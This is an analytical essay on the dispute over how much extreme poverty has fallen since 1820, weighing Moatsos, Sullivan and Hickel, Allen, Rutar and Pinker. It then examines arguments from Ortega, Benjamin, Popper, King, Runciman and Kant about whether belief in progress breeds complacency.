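| Latin America and Caribbean | 85 | 74 | 45 | 7 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 75 | 59 | 33 | 1 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 91 | 91 | 70 | 37 |
| East Asia | 78 | 76 | 82 | 5 |
| South and Southeast Asia | 69 | 66 | 67 | 10 |

Most of Asia was about as poor in 1950 as in 1820, so for much of humanity the improvement is only about 75 years old.

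Moatsos estimates that about as many people were extremely poor in 2018 (764 million) as in 1820 (757 million), after a peak of about 2 billion in 1995. World population grew from about 1 billion to 7.6 billion over the same period, so the number of people above the extreme poverty line rose from roughly 240 million to nearly 7 billion. The share of people in extreme poverty is the better measure of whether lives have improved, because it is the chance that a person picked at random is destitute. But the number of people in extreme poverty measures how much destitution remains, and anyone who thinks this matters most can fairly say that the world has made no progress on it since 1820.

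### How far to trust the figure for 1820

Moatsos grades his data on a scale from 1, for official statistics, to 4, for estimates from rough proxies. Every region gets a 4 for both 1820 and 1870, and East Asia and Eastern Europe still get a 4 for 1990. Before 1884, his price data cover only 23 per cent of the world's population, even when price indices are included. He filled many of the gaps with trends from neighbouring countries, using Poland's for much of Eastern Europe, and South Africa's and Ghana's for much of the rest of Africa.

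China is the largest single problem, because official prices in a planned economy show little about what people could buy. One way of handling these prices gives an extreme poverty rate of almost zero for China in 1990, and another gives almost 100 per cent. Moatsos averaged the two, although he considers both unrealistic, and suggests that the uncertainty in China's long-run rate could extend from 60 to 95 per cent. China had well over a third of the world's people in 1820, so this range alone would allow a world rate that year of between about 70 and 83 per cent.

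The figure of 76 per cent is therefore much too exact. But the trend would be reversed only if the true rate in 1820 were below 10 per cent, and none of these uncertainties is nearly large enough for that. Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel object instead that a chart starting in 1820 leaves out how people had become so poor by then.

More recent estimates from the World Bank (2026) put 824 million people, or 10.1 per cent of the world, below its extreme poverty line of $3 a day in 2024, with a projection of 9.8 per cent for 2026. The count depends heavily on where the line is set. The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (2025) objects that the Bank's latest change of line added 200 million people to the count, though none of them had become poorer as a result. The downward trend depends less on the line. The World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long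 time horizon*, which applies the new line to the past, shows the rate falling from about 60 per cent in 1950 to 10 per cent in 2025. The estimates for the earlier decades depend on strong assumptions about how much of each country's growth reached the poor. The Bank also found that progress since 1990 looks much more modest without China and India.

### Why it matters that the measures agree

Recorded incomes could rise without anyone living better if people started paying for things that used to be free, such as the turf and wildfowl that English labourers lost with the commons. To try to prevent this distortion, statisticians estimate the value of the food that farmers grow for themselves and add it to their incomes, as Roser explains in Our World in Data's *Extreme poverty*. They probably miss some of this food, especially for the nineteenth century.

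But an error of that sort would not make fewer children die or adults grow taller. People's height depends partly on how well they ate as children and how often they were ill, and armies measured their recruits for reasons that had nothing to do with economics. Young men in Western Europe gained about eleven centimetres on average between the 1870s and 1980. Parish clerks, army doctors and collectors of bread prices all made mistakes, but different ones, and it would be a strange coincidence if they all created the same false impression of improvement. This agreement between separate records is the best reason to believe the optimists, and a much stronger one than any single estimate for 1820.

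However, the measures are not all independent. Moatsos reports a correlation of −0.59 between poverty and GDP per person, so richer countries tended to have less poverty. But he used GDP to estimate many of the early incomes, so the correlation isn't independent evidence. Gapminder also derived some of its early child mortality figures from life expectancy. Over shorter periods, the measures sometimes move in opposite directions. In Britain and the United States, average heights fell during part of the nineteenth century while income per person was rising. The long-run agreement between the measures is good evidence that welfare improved, but it doesn't show that the improvement was steady or that higher incomes made people live longer.

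### What the averages leave out

An average can rise while some people gain nothing. According to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, average consumption rose from $13 to $22 a day worldwide between 1990 and 2026, but only from $1.80 to $1.95 among the extremely poor. The smaller rise understates the gains of people who were poor in 1990, because anyone who passes $3 a day leaves the group, as many have. The group's average could not have grown by 70 per cent, as the world's did, without exceeding $3. But the people who remain are about as poor as the extremely poor were a generation ago, and their consumption has fallen over the past decade. Roser makes a similar point about Madagascar, where average income was about $1.60 a day, so everyone would have been extremely poor even if incomes had been equal. Deaton made inequality a theme of *The Great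 Escape*, arguing that people who escape poverty and early death leave others behind.

Life expectancy does not measure how well people live. The World Health Organization puts healthy life expectancy at 62.8 years in 2023, more than ten years below total life expectancy and still 0.4 years below its 2019 level. The organization also estimates, as Global Issues reported, that the rate of healthy life lost to anxiety disorders rose by nearly 45 per cent between 2019 and 2023.

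GDP leaves out most unpaid work, including the cooking, cleaning and childcare that women have mostly done. If two parents paid each other to mind their children, GDP would rise even though the amount of childcare stayed the same. The omission can also hide real gains. GDP includes the price of a washing machine, for example, but not the hours of housework it saves. Rosling liked to describe the day his family got its first one. His grandmother, who had heated water over a fire and washed by hand all her life, sat and watched the whole cycle, and his mother now had time to take him to the library.

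None of these measures includes animals. People now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, far more than in 1800, when there were about a billion people to feed. Most are chickens, and many spend their lives crowded into sheds. Someone who gives even modest weight to a chicken's suffering could accept every chart in Pinker's book and still think the world as a whole has got worse.

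Income figures also omit environmental damage, since GDP includes the timber from a felled forest but subtracts nothing for the loss of the forest. The UN Development Programme has tried to measure some of this loss with a new index of how accessible nature is to people and how well countries protect it. According to Xinhua's *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026), countries with the highest human development average 0.61 on the index and those with the lowest average 0.62, while those in the middle score worst. Rich countries protect habitats better and provide more open space in their cities, but they emit more per person. Much of the harm from those emissions will fall on people not yet born, so no record of human welfare to date can include it.

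## The case that modern history created mass poverty

Optimists usually treat extreme poverty as the condition humanity started from. Roser wrote for Our World in Data that "what needs explanation is not poverty, but prosperity." Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel argue nearly the opposite in *Capitalism and extreme poverty* (2023). In their view, people in most times and places could feed, clothe and house themselves, and mass destitution appeared when war, famine or conquest cut them off from their livelihoods. They blame the spread of capitalism and colonial rule after about 1500 for making such conditions common. If they are right, part of the fall in poverty since 1820 is only a recovery from earlier harm.

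### Three objections to the poverty chart

They criticize the chart Pinker made famous, which shows about nine in ten people living on less than $1.90 a day in the early nineteenth century.

They object first that it joins two kinds of data. The figures from 1981 onwards come from household surveys, which are meant to count the food that families grow for themselves. The earlier figures come from estimates of GDP, which largely miss what people took from forests, rivers and common land, so enclosing a common can raise GDP while making people poorer. In India, GDP per person rose by 27 per cent between 1870 and 1921 while life expectancy fell by about a fifth. When past incomes are calculated backwards from a known recent income, an exaggerated growth rate makes them too low. Moatsos's basic-needs series has the same weakness for the years he projected from GDP.

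The second objection is that the $1.90-a-day poverty line relies on PPP exchange rates, which reflect prices across the whole economy, including many things that poor people seldom buy. If rice doubles in price while televisions get cheaper, a family can stay above the line and still become unable to feed itself. A poverty line based on the cost of basic needs avoids this problem.

Finally, the chart begins in 1820. Sullivan and Hickel follow the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, who dated capitalism to the Atlantic trade of the long sixteenth century (about 1450 to 1640), when north-western Europe began to draw cheap labour and materials from Eastern Europe and the Americas. On that dating, the chart leaves out the first three centuries of capitalism, including the conquest of the Americas and much of the slave trade, and makes the poverty of 1820 look as if it had always existed. Standard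 estimates show GDP per person falling between 1700 and 1820 by 43 per cent in China, 32 per cent in Mexico and 28 per cent in Peru. Sullivan and Hickel don't trust GDP as a measure of poverty, but they cite these figures to show that even the optimists' own kind of data would show a different trend if the chart started earlier.

### Measuring wages in baskets of food

In place of GDP, they used wages, heights and deaths. Economic historians compare wages across centuries with the welfare ratio, a labourer's yearly wage divided by the yearly cost of keeping a family at subsistence:

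welfare ratio = (daily wage × 250) ÷ (4 × yearly cost of one basket)

The 250 is an assumed number of working days a year, and the 4 stands for a family of four. A basket holds one person's food for a year, at roughly 1,940 to 2,200 kilocalories a day, plus a little cloth, fuel and lighting. Suppose a labourer earns 2 coins a day and a basket costs 100. He earns 500 a year and his family's four baskets cost 400, so his welfare ratio is 1.25. At a ratio of 1, the family can just get by.

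Older studies counted three baskets per family, one for each adult and half for each child, which would give the same labourer a ratio of 1.67. Robert Allen, who did much to develop the method, came to think that half a basket is too little for a growing child. Sullivan and Hickel recalculated everything with four baskets. This change makes past workers look poorer, which counts against their own claim that extreme poverty used to be unusual.

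Historians have also used different baskets for different regions. The basket for the longest European series includes better food and twice as much clothing as the baskets for other continents, so the data are more reliable for tracking changes within a region than for comparing regions.

Countries with higher welfare ratios tend to have lower poverty rates. Allen found that in countries where labourers' welfare ratio is above 2, about 5 per cent of people on average fall below the basic-needs poverty line. The average is 18 per cent where the ratio is between 1 and 2, and 36 per cent where it is below 1. Sullivan and Hickel assume that roughly the same relationship held in the past.

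### Five regions

In Europe, unskilled urban labourers earned enough to keep a family above subsistence for most of the past 600 years. Wages were high in the fifteenth century and fell steeply in the sixteenth. In the north-west they rose above their fifteenth-century level only in the 1880s, and in much of the rest of the continent only after the Second World War. Europeans born in the 1850s were shorter than Germans and Poles of the sixteenth century, the only nationalities with height data that early. Western Europe had 16 famine years in the fifteenth century and 61 in the seventeenth.

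The conquest of Latin America produced the lowest wage Sullivan and Hickel found anywhere. In the 1520s, Mexicans under forced labour received 3 per cent of a subsistence income. Massacre, slavery and disease reduced the region's population from perhaps 40 to 60 million to about 4 million within a century. Wages later recovered, and in the eighteenth century Mexican labourers earned more than twice the poverty line. Then Spain reorganised its colonies around mining and commercial farming, and by 1810 Mexican wages had fallen by about 70 per cent. In most countries in the region, wages passed their eighteenth-century peak in the 1960s.

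The only wage series for sub-Saharan Africa from before 1850 comes from Ghana. Labourers there earned more than subsistence in the seventeenth century, but their wages fell by 81 per cent between the 1720s and the 1860s, as the slave trade spread war and drove refugees into the coastal towns. Wages did not pass their 1660s level until the 1950s. Africans' average height fell under colonial rule and regained its 1860 level, also in the 1950s. But it had risen from 161 to 168 centimetres in the decades before 1850, when the slave trade was still at or near its peak. Sullivan and Hickel suggest that this rise may have been a recovery from worse conditions, but they have no earlier height data to support this.

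Indian wages were generally above the poverty line before the East India Company took control of Bengal in 1757 and often below it in the following century and a half. By the 2000s they had still not returned to their best levels of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Life expectancy fell from 26.7 years in the 1880s to 21.9 in the 1910s, a decade that included the influenza pandemic of 1918. Using the death rate of the 1880s as a baseline, Sullivan and Hickel calculated 50 million excess deaths between 1891 and 1920. Using the death rate of sixteenth- and seventeenth-century England, they calculated 165 million between 1881 and 1920. The larger figure assumes that Indians had once lived about as long as the English, which cannot be checked because the censuses behind these figures do not go back far enough.

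Chinese labourers earned about 50 per cent more than subsistence in the early eighteenth century and much less in the nineteenth, when Britain was forcing the country to accept imports of opium. Major famines increased from one or two a decade to six or seven after 1840. Wages recovered after the revolution of 1949, and the death rate fell very fast except during the great famine of 1958–61, which killed millions. Sullivan and Hickel blame that famine on dictatorship and censorship.

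They therefore date the start of lasting improvement to the 1880s in north-western Europe and the middle of the twentieth century elsewhere. They credit it to labour movements, independence movements and public services, but say this explanation needs more research.

### Allen's estimates for England and India

Allen's 2020 work gives the most direct evidence against the idea that almost everyone used to be destitute. For England, he used social tables, which list the number of families in each class and their incomes, to count the people below a basic-needs poverty line. He found that 20 to 30 per cent of the English were extremely poor in 1290, 5 to 10 per cent in 1688, and practically none by the nineteenth century. He also found no extreme poverty in the United States in the mid-nineteenth century, although the older chart, as Hickel pointed out, implied a rate of about 40 per cent there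 in 1820. Even enslaved Americans consumed slightly more than the poverty line, so a person could evidently live above it and still be very badly off.

For India, Allen used East India Company surveys of household consumption in Bihar, in which 23 per cent of people were below the poverty line in 1810. Wages had been much higher under the emperor Akbar, around 1600, so the poverty rate then may have been as low as in the more prosperous parts of Western Europe. In surveys from the 1980s, the poverty rate was over 50 per cent, and Allen called this high rate a development of the colonial era.

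These figures are very hard to reconcile with those of Moatsos, who put extreme poverty in 1820 at 73 per cent in Western Europe and 69 per cent in South and Southeast Asia. England was richer than most of Western Europe, and Bihar may not represent India, but those differences probably can't explain so large a gap. Part of the gap comes from Allen's poverty line. He assumed that people before about 1840 needed less clothing and lighting, because both were expensive and nobody expected the poor to have much of either. This lowers the line for earlier centuries, so fewer people count as poor. Sullivan and Hickel say they reached similar conclusions from wages without this allowance.

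If a quarter of the world had been extremely poor in 1820, the rate would still have fallen by 2018, but by about 15 percentage points instead of 66. Nobody has enough records to apply Allen's method to the whole world, and he warned that the Indian evidence was fragile.

### Whose wages, and for how many days

Most people in 1700 were peasants, and few lived mainly on daily wages in towns. Sullivan and Hickel reason that unskilled labourers were near the bottom of society, so if they could support a family, most other people probably could too. This is plausible for peasants with secure land, a few animals and access to a common, but less so for those with tiny plots and heavy rents. The wage records also come mainly from large institutions such as monasteries and colonial trading companies, which may have paid more or less than other employers.

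The assumption of 250 working days matters a great deal, and Sullivan and Hickel call it arbitrary. The labourer who earned 2 coins a day has a ratio of 1.25 if he works 250 days. The ratio falls to 1 at 200 days and 0.75 at 150, so a bad winter could put his family below subsistence. But the ratio also omits whatever his wife and children earned. The historian Klas Rönnbäck thought that Ghanaian labourers, who worked short days, might have added 70 to 90 per cent to their incomes by trading, farming and fishing.

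If the number of working days changed over time, the trend could be wrong as well as the level. The historian John Hatcher argued that nineteenth-century workers had steadier employment than fifteenth-century workers, and so earned more in a year even when their daily wage bought less. Other historians dispute this.

Welfare ratios also exclude almost everything new. A labourer in Delhi in the 2000s might earn fewer baskets than one in 1600, but his children could have vaccines and antibiotics. Sullivan and Hickel concede that this matters after 1950, and that South Asians now live far longer even though their welfare ratios have stagnated, but argue that something has gone wrong if a modern wage buys no more food than a wage did 400 years ago. Their complaint about wages is fair, but life expectancy in India is now close to 70, and it would be odd to conclude that Indians are no better off.

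### Whether capitalism was the cause

Wages fell in Europe after 1500, but this does not prove that capitalism lowered them. Many of the scholars who compiled the wage data prefer the Malthusian explanation, in which wages were exceptionally high in the fifteenth century and fell back to their usual level as the population recovered from the Black Death. If they are right, measuring from the fifteenth century is misleading because it starts from a peak, and the critics of the 1820 start date may also have chosen a date that favors their argument.

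Sullivan and Hickel answer that how many people the land can feed depends on politics. Mexican wages were at subsistence level in 1800, when the population was 5 million, yet the same territory may have supported as many as 18 million people before the conquest. They also note that China produced at least as much grain per person during its late nineteenth-century famines as India had available after independence, when India avoided mass famine. These comparisons are good evidence that rulers and markets can cause starvation even when there is enough food, but they explain much less about why European wages fell in the sixteenth century.

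The sociologist Tibor Rutar replied in *Re-examining extreme poverty before and after the transition to capitalism, 1300s–1900s* (2024), using largely the same wage series. He agrees that far fewer than 90 per cent of people lived in extreme poverty before capitalism, but disputes when capitalism began. He defines it by secure property and by producers who must compete in markets to survive, and he treats sustained growth in GDP per person as evidence of it. By this test, only England and perhaps the Netherlands were capitalist before 1800. Labourers' wages in London, Antwerp and Amsterdam held up after 1500, while those in most other European cities fell. Wages also fell in Paris and Strasbourg, which Wallerstein's theory places in the capitalist core.

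Both definitions partly settle the question in advance. If an economy counts as capitalist only once it grows steadily, capitalism will tend to look good for living standards. If conquest for profit counts as capitalism, the harm done by the conquistadors will count against it. Rutar acknowledges that no evidence can prove a definition false, and accepts that Sullivan and Hickel have made their case under Wallerstein's definition.

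Rutar's evidence from outside Europe is harder to answer. Japan had almost no contact with the West until 1853, yet unskilled labourers in Tokyo earned less than subsistence throughout the period from 1741 to 1865. Sullivan and Hickel took their Chinese figures from the same study that contains these Japanese ones, but they left out the Japanese figures without saying why. According to a study published after theirs, 51 per cent of people in the Aztec Empire lived below the line just before the Spanish arrived, and another 43 per cent lived right at it. These cases suggest that extreme poverty could be common without European conquest or any obvious catastrophe. However, Rutar finds that wages in India did fall after colonial expansion, as Sullivan and Hickel maintain.

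### China in the 1990s

By the World Bank's $1.90 line, extreme poverty in China fell from 66 per cent in 1990 to 19 per cent in 2005. By the basic-needs poverty line with official Chinese prices, it rose from 0.2 per cent in 1990 to 68 per cent in 1995 and was still 24 per cent in 2005. In *China's capitalist reforms are said to have moved 800 million*, Sullivan, Hickel and Moatsos concluded that the market reforms economists usually credit with ending mass poverty in China had increased it.

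The difference comes from the price of food. The planned economy kept official food prices very low, so on paper almost any income was enough to buy the basket. When the state lifted the controls, food became much more expensive relative to other goods, and many incomes no longer covered the basket. But, as Moatsos himself objected, people may not have been able to buy the goods at the official prices. Sullivan and Hickel reply that a large body of research shows China's socialist system generally delivered food and other essentials, and that people's health improved greatly under it.

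That reply supports the view that the World Bank's line exaggerates Chinese poverty before the reforms, but a rate of 0.2 per cent is still hard to believe. A rise from there to 68 per cent would mean around 800 million people became destitute within five years. A disaster that large should have raised the death rate sharply, and Sullivan and Hickel cite no such rise for those years. Higher food prices may well have hurt many poor families in ways that the World Bank's method misses, but the official prices probably make the change look far larger than it was.

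China also affects the latest global estimates. In *Has Extreme Poverty Really Plunged Since the 1980s?*, Hickel, Sullivan and Moatsos (2025) challenged the World Bank's finding that extreme poverty fell from 47 per cent of the world in 1981 to around 10 per cent today. In their basic-needs series, the share fell only from 23 per cent in 1980 to 17 per cent in 2011, and the number of extremely poor people rose from 1.01 billion to 1.20 billion. They add that most of the harm came in the 1980s and 1990s, when a further billion people fell into extreme poverty, and that the situation improved somewhat in the 2000s.

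This series uses the original Chinese prices, as Hickel, Moatsos and Sullivan (2024) explained when they published an earlier version. China had more than a fifth of the world's people in 1980. If its true poverty rate that year was 50 percentage points higher than those prices imply, the world rate was about 34 per cent instead of 23, and it had halved by 2011. The last point in the series also comes from Allen, who used different price data, which Hickel and colleagues say may affect the trend after 2008. They have no comparable figures after 2011 and point instead to United Nations surveys in which the share of people with moderate or severe food insecurity rose from 23 per cent in 2014 to 30 per cent in 2020. That rise is a reason for concern, but the surveys measure something broader than extreme poverty, and 2020 was a pandemic year.

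### The exchange with Pinker and Roser

The argument became public in January 2019, after Bill Gates shared the long-run chart on Twitter and Hickel attacked it in *The Guardian*. Pinker replied that Hickel's picture of the past was "a romantic fairy tale, devoid of citations or evidence." He argued that the choice of poverty line did not matter, because incomes had risen at every level. He added that longer lives, lower child mortality and better schooling confirmed the trend.

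In *A Letter to Steven Pinker (and Bill Gates, for that matter)*, Hickel (2019) answered that the size of the fall depends greatly on the poverty line. At $7.40 a day, which one researcher had proposed as the income needed for a normal lifespan, the share of people in poverty fell only from 71 per cent in 1981 to 58 per cent in 2013, while the number in poverty rose from 3.2 to 4.2 billion. Outside China, the share rose from 62 to 68 per cent between 1980 and 2000. Pinker was right that the world's share fell at either line, but wrong to treat the choice of line as irrelevant.

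Hickel also proposed judging progress by comparing the amount of poverty with the world's ability to end it. By this standard, he argued, the world is doing worse than ever, because rich people's incomes have grown so much faster than poverty has fallen. This is a moral judgement about what people owe one another, and no poverty statistics could refute it. But whether poor people live better than their grandparents did is a separate question.

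The economics writer Noah Smith, in the Noahpinion post *Against Hickelism*, thought that Hickel denied the fall in poverty because he believed that admitting it would vindicate free-market capitalism. Whether or not this is fair to Hickel, people on both sides tend to treat the size of the improvement and the merits of capitalism as one question. But public health services could account for much of a large fall in poverty, and it would not follow from a small fall that markets had failed.

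Roser's Our World in Data has since replaced its older long-run estimates, which were based on GDP and the $1.90 line, with Moatsos's basic-needs series. This answers much of the objection about prices, but not the ones about GDP and the starting date. Moatsos (2022), in *Long-Run Trends and Confidence Intervals in the Cost of Basic Needs*, also found that nineteenth-century poverty was lower when he measured it by whether people could afford basic foods than when he used all prices in the economy. With a more demanding line based on a healthy diet, and a generous allowance for error, he put poverty at 85 per cent in 1820 and almost 35 per cent in 2018. By that measure the rate fell by more than half, but the number of poor people more than tripled.

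### Where the two sides agree

Hickel wrote to Pinker that the gains in life expectancy, mortality and education were "fantastic news that we should celebrate." Both sides accept that most people now live much longer than people anywhere did in 1800, that living conditions in much of the world improved rapidly after 1950, and that colonial conquest and famine killed enormous numbers of people. They disagree about how poor ordinary people were before 1800, how much poverty has fallen since 1980, and how much credit or blame capitalism deserves.

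The extreme poverty line used in the dispute over past wages is also a very low standard. Rutar warns against concluding that life above it was even moderately acceptable, and notes that Sullivan and Hickel never say it was. Close to half of all children died young, including many whose fathers earned more than a subsistence wage.

Neither account supports the claim that progress is inevitable. Roser thinks that people had to work hard to escape poverty, while Sullivan and Hickel think that people with power created much of it and could do so again. In Ghana, a labourer's wage in the 1860s bought about a fifth of what it had in the 1720s, although the world economy had grown a great deal in between.

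## The arguments over whether belief in progress weakens effort

Few scholars on either side of the poverty dispute think that improvement looks after itself. The worry about complacency concerns everyone else: the voters, officials and donors who can see that life has got better and seldom ask why. Writers have put the worry in different terms for about a century, but the argument runs in four steps:

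1. People who have lived with improvement come to think that it is natural or assured.
2. They therefore see less need for upkeep, and do less of it.
3. The improvement depends on upkeep.
4. It therefore falters, perhaps after a long delay.

Neglect is hard to notice because its effects are delayed. If a town stops painting its iron bridge, the bridge will stand for years, and the decision to cut the painting budget will seem more sensible each year.

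Most of the writers who made the argument famous described a state of mind they thought they saw around them. Some worried about people who take what they have for granted, and others about people who are sure that more is coming. Experiments can test whether people who see progress do less, and the history of medicine and of economic growth can show which gains need upkeep, but most of these writers used neither.

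### Taking civilisation for nature

In *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930), the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset worried mainly that people took the nineteenth century's achievements for granted. Europe's population had grown from 180 million in 1800 to 460 million in 1914, and ordinary people had come to enjoy comfort, public order and equality before the law. Ortega considered liberal democracy combined with technical knowledge the best form of public life yet known, but he argued that its success had put it at risk. Because the roads, medicines and courts never seemed to fail, the people who inherited them thought of them as they thought of air, which nobody has to make. He compared these people to a spoiled child, "the heir who behaves exclusively as a mere heir", and gave the example of a mob that goes looking for bread when food runs short and usually wrecks the bakeries.

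He gave two explanations for this. The population had grown so fast that schools had time to teach people how to use modern techniques but not the principles behind them. Civilisation also gets more complicated as it advances, so each generation has more to master just to keep what it has.

His best evidence was the public's attitude to science. Everyone could see that laboratories produced new anaesthetics and vaccines, and that more laboratories would produce more of them. Yet he saw no sign that the public would make any sacrifice to pay for more laboratories, and he thought scientists had become outcasts since the First World War. He also mocked anyone who believed that North Americans could carry on science if Europe disappeared. After 1945, however, governments spent far more on research than ever before, and American laboratories led the world. People who had never thought about the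 principles of physics were willing to pay for it, though fear of another war was a major reason.

Ortega also warned that thirty years of rule by such people would return Europe to barbarism. Much of Europe sank into barbarism within ten, which made him seem prophetic. The National Interest's *Ortega and the Myth of the Mass* argues that he does not deserve the credit. There is good reason to agree, since the disaster hardly came about because life had been too easy. The Germans who voted for Hitler in 1932 had lived through a lost war, an inflation that wiped out their savings and then mass unemployment, and few of them can have taken comfort for granted.

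Ortega's remedy was knowledge of history. He thought that people could preserve an advanced civilisation only if they knew its history, and that even Europe's leaders knew less history than their predecessors had. The heirs he describes are complacent because they don't know how people used to live. A progress narrative might help them, since people who know that nearly half of all children used to die can't easily think that child survival is natural. Steven Pinker, the optimist whom critics most often accuse of encouraging complacency, also blames it on ignorance of the past. At the start of *Enlightenment Now*, he writes that people take long lives, clean water and plentiful food for granted when these are "human accomplishments, not cosmic birthrights", and that countries can lose them again.

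### Believing that history is on one's side

Ortega also complained that liberals and Marxists alike expected the future they wanted to arrive as surely as an eclipse, and so had stopped trying to guide events towards it. Ignorance of history cannot explain their complacency, since both groups had a theory of history.

The German critic Walter Benjamin argued that belief in progress had weakened his own side. He wrote *On the Concept of History* (1940) as a Jewish exile in France, a few months before he killed himself while trying to escape the Nazis. In it he tried to explain why the German labour movement, the largest in Europe, had collapsed in 1933. He thought nothing had corrupted the workers so much as the belief that they were "swimming with the tide". They believed new machinery was carrying them forward, and from there it was a short step to thinking that factory work was itself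 a political achievement. Their party's theorists taught that humanity as a whole was progressing, without limit, and that nothing could stop it. Benjamin linked this faith to the party leaders' trust in their mass following and their submission to a party machine that nobody controlled.

Benjamin thought the Social Democrats had made workers lose their hatred and their readiness for sacrifice by telling them that they would redeem future generations. He believed people draw both from the memory of enslaved ancestors, not from the thought of liberated grandchildren. If he was right, stories about past suffering can sustain effort better than stories about future success. He also disliked hearing people say with surprise that the things they were living through were "still" possible in the twentieth century, because only someone who assumes that history improves would be surprised.

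Benjamin's charge is an incomplete explanation of 1933. It fits the Social Democrats' habits over the previous forty years better than their conduct in 1932 and 1933. In July 1932 the national government removed them from office in Prussia, the largest German state. Their leaders decided against a general strike mainly because they expected it to fail, with some six million people out of work and the army on the other side. They acted out of despair or a sober reading of the odds, not confidence that history was on their side. In March 1933 the party's deputies were also the only ones to vote against the law that gave Hitler dictatorial powers, and they did so with stormtroopers standing in the chamber.

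The Austrian philosopher Karl Popper made a similar charge against the Communists. He said they hardly resisted when the fascists took power because they were sure that fascism would last a few months and hasten the revolution. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he attacked the general doctrine behind such confidence, which he called historicism, the belief that laws govern history and that whoever discovers them can foretell humanity's destiny. Quillette's *The Open Society and Its New Enemies* (2025) traces the idea's appeal from the Apostles awaiting the second coming to the Marxists awaiting the fall of capitalism.

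Popper's main argument against historicism, in *The Poverty of Historicism*, is that nobody can predict the course of history in full, because what people know has a large influence on what happens. Nobody can predict today what people will discover only tomorrow, since anyone who could would already have made the discovery. He added that historicists confuse trends with laws. Unlike a law of physics, which holds everywhere, a trend lasts only while the conditions behind it last, so one that has continued for centuries can change within a decade. The fall in child mortality since 1800 is a trend in this sense. It gives some reason to expect a further fall next year, but much less if the clinics close.

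Popper thought historicism was also a moral failing, because it lets people hand their decisions over to history. Humanists UK's *Karl Popper* reproduces a passage in which he insisted that nobody can shift responsibility for ethical decisions to God, nature, society or history. He wrote, "Instead of posing as prophets we must become the makers of our fate," a line that Cornelissen (2014) uses as a chapter epigraph in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*.

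Martin Luther King Jr. met a milder form of the same belief among people who wished him well. In April 1963 eight white clergymen in Alabama called the protests he was leading against segregation "unwise and untimely", and he answered them in *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963). He also mentioned a white sympathiser in Texas, who had written to him that black Americans would surely get equal rights eventually and that he might be in too great a hurry. King thought this view rested on the strange idea that the flow of time itself cures injustice. He replied that time is neutral, and that people of ill will had used it much better than people of good will. "Human progress never rolls in on wheels of inevitability," he wrote. He argued that it comes through tireless work, and that without this work the passage of time benefits people who want nothing to change.

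King's target was narrower than Benjamin's. The Texan was a bystander, rather than a party member who had stopped fighting because he expected to win. The belief that justice would come anyway gave him a respectable reason to stay out of the fight. He also lost nothing by waiting, since he could already vote and eat at any lunch counter.

Yet King told his followers that they would win. In the same letter he expressed complete confidence in the outcome of the struggle in Birmingham, and in his speeches he liked to say that the arc of the moral universe is long but bends toward justice. These positions may be consistent, because the effect of a belief in progress on effort may depend a good deal on whether the person who holds it is already at work. A marcher who faces police dogs has already decided to act and needs some assurance that her courage will not be wasted. The Texan had not decided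 to act, and he used the same assurance as an excuse.

### Learning from survival

The Cambridge political scientist David Runciman argues that citizens become complacent from experience, without needing a theory of history. In *The Confidence Trap* (2013), he examined seven crisis years for democracies between 1918 and 2008, starting from two observations by Alexis de Tocqueville, the French aristocrat who toured the United States in the 1830s. Tocqueville thought that democracies make more mistakes than other governments but also correct more of them. As a result, they look dreadful at any given moment but do well in the long run.

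Citizens of such a system can grow impatient, because the benefits never seem to arrive when people want them, or complacent, because things have always come right before. Runciman had hoped to find that a crisis shakes people out of both, but he concluded that it does not. In the first half of 1918, politicians and journalists in the Western capitals panicked, and some of them envied Germany its iron-willed generals. Then the democracies turned out to be winning, largely because they could drop failed policies while the German command could not. But the same flexibility kept them from holding on to what they had won, and they soon moved on to other things and squandered the peace.

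Runciman argued that after a century of surviving crises, people have come to believe they can survive any crisis. In his account, democracies let debts and other long-term problems build up because they trust themselves to adapt when things get really bad, and see no need to adapt sooner. He compares this to games of chicken, which are harmless "until they go wrong", in a passage quoted in *Flirting with Disaster*, Plattner's (2014) review of his book.

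The confidence in this story is more troubling than the faith of Benjamin's party theorists because it is reasonable. Democracies have recovered from one crisis after another, but partly because people were frightened and acted. If citizens conclude from this record that they need not be frightened next time, they remove one of the causes of recovery. Runciman also mostly followed countries that are still democracies, such as the United States and Britain. Citizens of Weimar Germany, whose democracy collapsed in 1933, would have drawn a different conclusion.

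This kind of complacency can lead people to use an institution as a weapon as well as to neglect it. Tocqueville called the attitude democratic fatalism, and the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Confidence Trap* explains that he saw it could produce both recklessness and resignation. Runciman gave his talk on the book two months after Congress had let the American government shut down for sixteen days. He suspected that politicians felt free to do this because they assumed the system could survive anything they did to it.

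One of Runciman's own findings is hard to reconcile with the argument. He found that writers had announced a crisis of democracy in every decade of the past hundred years, including the prosperous ones. In 1974, for example, the columnist James Reston described the political decline of the West as an ominous reality, just before a great wave of new democracies began. A public that reads such warnings every decade is not obviously overconfident. Runciman's best reply would be that false alarms teach people to ignore alarms. That may be true, but it would mean that pessimists are partly to blame for complacency.

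### Why effort may need hope

Immanuel Kant made the classic case for the other side. He did not think anyone could prove progress from the facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1784 argument began from the premise that nature gives no creature an ability in vain. Human beings have abilities, above all reason, that nobody can fully develop in one lifetime. So the species must develop them over many generations, and it can do this fully only under free governments at peace with one another. The argument has not lasted, because people since Darwin have had little reason to accept its premise, given examples such as cave fish with eyes that cannot see.

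In a 1793 essay, Kant wrote that people would never seriously have wanted to do anything for the common good without the hope of better times. He was answering the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn, who thought that individuals improve but humanity as a whole rises and slips back between fixed limits. Kant replied that Mendelssohn himself must have hoped for more, because he had worked so hard to educate and improve his own people. No one could sensibly take on such work, Kant argued, without expecting others to continue it after their death.

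Many of the most important aims, such as ending slavery or making war rare, take longer than one life. Nobody can wholeheartedly pursue an aim that she thinks impossible, so a person who devotes her life to one of these aims has to suppose that it can be achieved and that later generations will not undo her work. If she came to believe that such gains are always undone, she would have to give up the aim or pursue it as an empty gesture. Kant also thought that believing in progress could help bring it about. He called the idea useful and said that it opens "a consoling prospect into the future" (quoted in Bielenberg, *Moral Action and Religious Ends in Kant*). *A Kantian Philosophy of Hope for the 21st Century?* (Vereb 2023) applies the idea to climate change and pandemics, which threaten to paralyse people morally and politically.

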